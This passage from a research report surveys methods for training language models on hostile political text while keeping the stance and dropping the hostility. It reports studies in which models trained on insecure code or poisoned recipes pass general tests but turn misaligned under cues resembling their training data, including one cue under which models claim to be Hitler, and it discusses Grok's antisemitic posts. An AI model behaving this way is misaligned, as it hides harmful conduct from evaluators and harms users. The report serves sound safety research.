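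Even if an audit of Grok 4.7 found no problems, it would not show why the model had improved. Between July 2025 and October 2026, xAI replaced the model several times and changed the prompt, and it may also have changed the training data, the search system and the filters. 80,000 Hours reports decent evidence that the July posts came from a new model that xAI had quietly released that weekend, in which case the model and the prompt changed within days of each other. There is also no left-wing Grok to compare it with. If a company told a chatbot that it was not afraid to offend conservatives and had it post in angry left-wing threads, the chatbot might well end up celebrating political murders.

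xAI could settle much of this with its own records. It still has the three instructions, and each can be on or off, which makes eight versions of the prompt. The company could run all eight on the same model, with and without access to X, in calm and hostile threads from both left and right, and score stance, hostility and extremity separately. Outsiders can make a start without xAI's help, because Convovo published each of Grok's answers, and a judge model could score all 1,437 for contempt in an afternoon.

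## Tests of ways to keep the view and drop the hostility

A developer whose only examples of a view are hostile can clean the text before training, change how the model learns from it, or correct the model after training. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly on traits such as malice, flattery or writing in capital letters. Very few have checked whether the model keeps a political stance once the hostility is removed.

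### Deleting or rewriting hostile posts

Hu and colleagues removed most of a small model's bias by deleting sentences that praised "us" or criticised "them". But deletion also changes what the remaining text is about. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this change in 5 million political tweets from a random sample of American accounts.

They used a language model trained on Twitter to turn each tweet into 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings became nearby points. They then deleted every tweet above a chosen Perspective score and compared the cloud of points before and after, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

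distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two clouds, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe their spread, and Σ is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term grows when the centre moves, and the second grows when the spread changes.

Deleting the tweets that scored above 0.8 for toxicity, about 3% of the total, changed the cloud about as much as deleting four of the 67 topics at random, which removes about 6% of the tweets. Deleting 3% of the tweets at random had almost no effect, so the toxic tweets seem to contain a disproportionate share of the unusual content. Deleting them mainly reduced the cloud's spread, and the topics that lost most included insults to politicians, racism, Trump and Black Lives Matter.

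Some of this change is welcome, because a developer wants to remove toxic language. To measure the rest, Habibi and colleagues removed the directions that distinguish toxic tweets from polite versions of the same tweets, then repeated the measurement. The change was somewhat smaller but still substantial. People therefore use toxic language more about some subjects than others, so a developer who deletes toxic language also loses some of the subject matter.

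Rewriting toxic tweets changed the cloud less than deleting them did. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the tweets that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, which lowered their average score from 0.71 to 0.26. The advantage over deletion was small in topics where toxic language was central to the discussion.

The published examples show two ways rewriting can go wrong. One tweet proposes putting several minorities on an island together. The rewritten version gives the groups more respectful names but keeps the proposal, so it is politer but still extreme. Another tweet makes accusations against Muhammad, and its rewritten version says only that people have described him in various ways, which removes the position along with the hostility.

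A developer could avoid both problems by first scoring posts for extremity and discarding those that take an extreme position. A model would then rewrite the rest, and a judge would check that each post still took the same side. The new tone also matters, since the warm replies in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment made models less accurate. Habibi and colleagues were studying social media moderation and didn't train a model on the original or rewritten tweets, so we don't know how much stance or hostility a model would learn from the rewrites.

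Cleaning text by its wording also misses data that harms a model for other reasons, such as the false news events that safety screening mostly let through. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also screened those datasets with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues had proposed for spotting suspicious training data. The vectors' scores reflected that the claims were false, but were similar for the two ways of presenting them, even though one caused more misalignment. A developer therefore still has to train a model on the data and test it.

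### Leaving toxic text in pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for keeping some toxic text in training data because a model trained on very little of it may store toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with unrelated features. Steering against toxicity would then damage those features too.

They first tested this in a tiny transformer whose internal state had only four dimensions. It had to learn 12 sequences, which served as its features. For each feature, they measured

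entanglement = the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction

With 12 features in four dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. Sequences with few examples in the training data were more entangled than the others. Adding examples of them brought their entanglement down toward the average for the rest, about 0.8.

Li and colleagues then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, for every version and varied the share of posts from the forum 4chan from 0% to 25% of the total. They then steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths and scored the output with Perspective.

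The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts, which gave the best results. ToxiGen prompts concern demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts are unfinished sentences chosen to provoke toxic endings. Prediction error is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Prediction error |
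|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering and had a lower prediction error. The advantage is less clear for stronger steering. At an error of about 2.85, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts than the clean model did at 2.88. Strong steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity the most but made its predictions much worse.

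The toxic data also helped when the researchers detoxified the model by training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this training, the model's ToxiGen toxicity score was 27.45 with 10% 4chan data and 38.86 without it. The data helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, where the scores were 37.62 with it and 39.27 without it.

Li and colleagues did not test political stance, which is a serious gap because the posts they used come from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where hostility and far-right views often appear together. In Prieto and colleagues' word-list network, features that occurred together received similar directions. If the same happened in Olmo-1B, its toxicity direction could contain some right-wing politics, and steering against that direction could push the model left. Using hostile text from the left, the right and non-political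 forums should reduce this risk. The Perspective scores are also a poor measure of calm extremism.

Most developers can't pretrain a model again, but they can still reduce toxicity while it generates text. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) make small random changes to the numerical form of the prompt, score the resulting continuations for toxicity, and then adjust that numerical form in the direction that lowers the score. The method usually needs fewer than four steps and stops once the score falls below 0.5. In most settings, it balanced low toxicity and fluency better than the other methods they compared.

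They also limited how far the prompt could move from its original meaning, but they didn't measure whether the answer still took the same side. The stopping rule has another drawback for political text. A calm extremist answer may score below 0.5 from the start, and the method would then leave it unchanged.

### Keeping a stance from spreading to other topics

A developer who wants to change a model's views on immigration could try to protect its other views by freezing part of the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* tests one such method, InhibitFT, which freezes the general political neurons described earlier and trains the rest.

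The researchers fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics: crime, race, the economy, immigration, gender and science. For each topic, they gave every neuron a score:

score = √[average of (activation in the right-leaning version − activation in the left-leaning version)²]

They kept the top 5% of neurons for each topic. Neurons on all six lists counted as general and made up about 4.35% of the neurons in a model. The six lists were therefore nearly identical, which fits the finding that training on one topic shifts views on others. However, some of these neurons may change a lot in any fine-tuning. Comparing two versions trained on different non-political text would help rule this out.

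The researchers tested what the neurons do by copying their activations from a right-leaning version of a model into the original model while it was writing. Copying the general neurons' activations moved the answers to the right on all topics, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected the matching topic.

They then trained right-leaning models with and without InhibitFT. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left (−1) or right (+1), and the researchers averaged the labels to get a stance for each topic. They measured spillover as

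spillover = √[average over the other five topics of (stance after − stance before)²]

The table averages their results over the six training topics.

| Model | Spillover with ordinary fine-tuning | Spillover with InhibitFT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 35% |

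The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, which seems to refer to the fall of roughly 0.2 points in most of the models. The reduction is larger as a share of the original spillover. It also varied by topic, and for models trained on immigration it ranged from 9% in Qwen2.5-3B to 40% in Qwen2.5-7B. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help.

Freezing more neurons does not always reduce spillover. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the topic of crime, spillover was 0.43 with a 5% threshold and 0.70 with a 25% one. The researchers' explanation is that a looser threshold separates general neurons from topic-specific ones less accurately.

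With InhibitFT, the models still moved right on the topic they were trained on, which is the best evidence for any of these remedies that the intended stance survives. However, the researchers tested it only with right-leaning data, and at least 60% of the average spillover remained. They checked the answers for grammar and relevance, but not for accuracy. They also didn't measure hostility, and there is little reason to expect InhibitFT to reduce it, because a model trained on contemptuous examples about immigration can still learn to be contemptuous about immigration.

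### Supplying the hostility during training

Chen and colleagues developed preventative steering, in which the developer adds a steering vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains, then removes it before anyone uses the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the vector as supplying a constant "dose" of the trait. The model can then match hostile examples with the vector's help, so its weights don't have to become as hostile.

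Grant and colleagues tested preventative steering by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. After training on moderately malicious answers, the model's malice score was 34.3 out of 100 without steering and 1.3 with it. After training on severely malicious answers, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. A random vector of the same size barely helped, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

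Preventative steering can also weaken traits the developer wants to keep. In the earlier experiment with malicious answers in capital letters, it cut the malice score by 59% but also cut the share of text in capitals by 49%. If it weakened a political stance as much as it did the capitals, the developer would lose about half of the stance along with the hostility. The loss could be larger, because a stance is probably closer in meaning to hostility than capital letters are to malice. Adding calm examples of the same stance might make up for the loss, but nobody seems to have tried this.

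Preventative steering is more useful than inoculation when a model has already learned the trait. Grant and colleagues took a very malicious model and trained it further on malicious answers. Compared with training without protection, preventative steering made the model 61.0 points less malicious, while inoculation that rotated among three prompts made it only 0.7 points less malicious. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt worked somewhat better, but still much less well than preventative steering.

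The training signal helps explain the difference. Without protection, training on malicious answers pushed the model's activations further in the malicious direction. Adding the vector (preventative steering) reversed that push, while inoculation mostly reduced it to near zero. When the researchers removed this part of the signal, preventative steering became weaker but still worked, so the push is only part of the explanation.

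A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes the unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. Developers can find the direction by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* points out that if the dataset contains both a wanted and an unwanted trait, some of the largest changes will reflect the wanted one. A developer who compared a model before and after training on angry restrictionist posts could end up removing the restrictionism. The paper solves this by finding the direction with a small model add-on that has learned only the unwanted trait.

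### Asking for the hostility during training

Inoculation prompting follows similar reasoning but needs no access to activations, because the developer asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and removes that request after training. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), contains the closest test so far of keeping an argument while dropping its hostility.

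The researchers collected 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and others try to change it. They kept only replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and trained a base version of Qwen2-7B to write them. The inoculation prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply. In the comparison condition, they trained the model normally and asked it to behave well only at test time.

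Four of the five inoculation prompts lowered harassment further than the comparison did. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, didn't work. Stronger wording worked better. For example, asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply helped more than asking for a "harassing" one. The four successful prompts also made the replies slightly more persuasive according to a judge model, although the judge may simply score polite writing higher.

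This suggests that a model can learn to argue from hostile examples without learning all of their hostility. It doesn't show that the model would keep a particular stance, because the replies argue against whatever the original poster believes and so take many different sides. The researchers could repeat the experiment with one model trained only on replies that favour lower immigration and another trained only on replies that favour higher immigration. If both models kept their stance, inoculation would look much more useful for this problem.

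Inoculation can weaken other things the model is supposed to learn. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, telling it to speak Spanish during training also impaired its learning of the capitals. This didn't happen with a Qwen model. Wichers and colleagues found that their method made the model worse at following instructions when used on non-toxic Reddit replies, but not when used on coding data.

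Most political datasets contain both hostile and calm posts, and another of Tan and colleagues' experiments suggests a way to train on them. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French, and added "You always speak in Spanish" only to the Spanish half. The model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time when trained without the instruction, but reliably answered in French when trained with it. A developer could add an instruction to be contemptuous only to the hostile posts. The model might then learn the view from both kinds of post but take its default tone from the calm ones.

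The instruction has to describe the trait. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about hidden errors in code reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. A developer can easily describe hostility but may not know which fringe beliefs a dataset contains. A broad description may be enough, since "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked on three quite different datasets, including one about unpopular tastes in art and music.

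### When a remedy hides the problem

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that a model can pass general tests after a remedy and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. They examined three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation.

One experiment tested mixing by training models on insecure code combined with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions. When the same questions came with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the rates with this prompt were 43.3% and 31.2%.

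The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions safely, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Later training on harmless data worked much better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this is about ten times the rate without the prompt, but it is still a large improvement. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers, so the later training did not quite eliminate the misalignment.

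Inoculation left more misalignment behind. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction prevented misalignment when there was no system prompt, but harmless system prompts brought it back, including one that told the model to be "maximally truth-seeking".

Misalignment was especially common when the system prompt told the model not to be afraid to offend the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post, two of the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The original GPT-4.1 did not misbehave with the same prompt. This supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that such instructions cause misbehavior only when something in the model already makes it prone to it, although the researchers asked general questions and didn't place GPT-4.1 in a hostile thread on X.

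Even the opposite of the inoculation prompt can act as a cue. In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told GPT-4.1 to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no system prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. They nearly always did with the inoculation prompt, and often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer cues, so results from a single prompt are a poor guide to the method.

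These findings also weaken an earlier piece of evidence for speaker inference. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a good reason, such as teaching. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A benign reason for the bad examples still helps, but it may not fully remove their effect.

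Two changes made inoculation safer. With the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. It gave none with the related prompts. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included their reasoning lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier version without reasoning. A developer might therefore do better with arguments the model itself has written than with posts scraped from a forum.

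None of these experiments involved ordinary political views, but the warning probably applies to those too. When Graham and colleagues mixed equal amounts of slanted economics answers and ordinary assistant examples, the slant spread much less to other topics. They didn't report testing those models with prompts designed to resemble the economics data. Such prompts might have made the slant reappear on other topics.

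Developers are well placed to look for this because they know what they trained on. They should repeat their tests in the format of the training text, on its subjects, and with both the inoculation prompt and its opposite. An outside auditor who hasn't seen the data would have to guess the cues.

### How the remedies compare

The table compares the remedies on the four requirements for success. An empty cell means that the studies covered in this report did not test the remedy against that requirement. Many of the results are for a related property, such as malice instead of hostility, so each cell lists what the researchers measured.

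| Remedy | Stance moves | Hostility and extremity do not rise | Other topics stay put | Accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting hostile text | Generally moved in Feng and colleagues' models | Bias against outgroups returned to about its original level in Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 | | Misinformation detection fell slightly in some of Feng and colleagues' models |
| Rewriting hostile text | | | | |
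| Toxic pretraining data, then steering | | Toxicity fell well below the level of the unsteered clean model | | Prediction error rose slightly with weak steering and a lot with strong steering |
| Adjusting the prompt while the model writes | | Toxicity fell | | |
| Freezing general political neurons | Moved right as intended | | Spillover fell by 33% to 40% on average | Grammar and relevance hardly changed |
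| Preventative steering | | Malice fell by 59% to 96% | | |
| Inoculation prompting | | Harassment fell with four of five prompts | | Instruction following got worse with Reddit data |
| Mixing in ordinary examples | | Extremity fell in the right-leaning economics model, but cues revived misalignment in other models | Spillover fell by 90% in the right-leaning economics model and 50% in the left-leaning one | Truthfulness did not fall in the fish-recipe model |
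| Later training on harmless data | | Misaligned answers fell to 0.41% even with a cue | | Truthfulness hardly changed |
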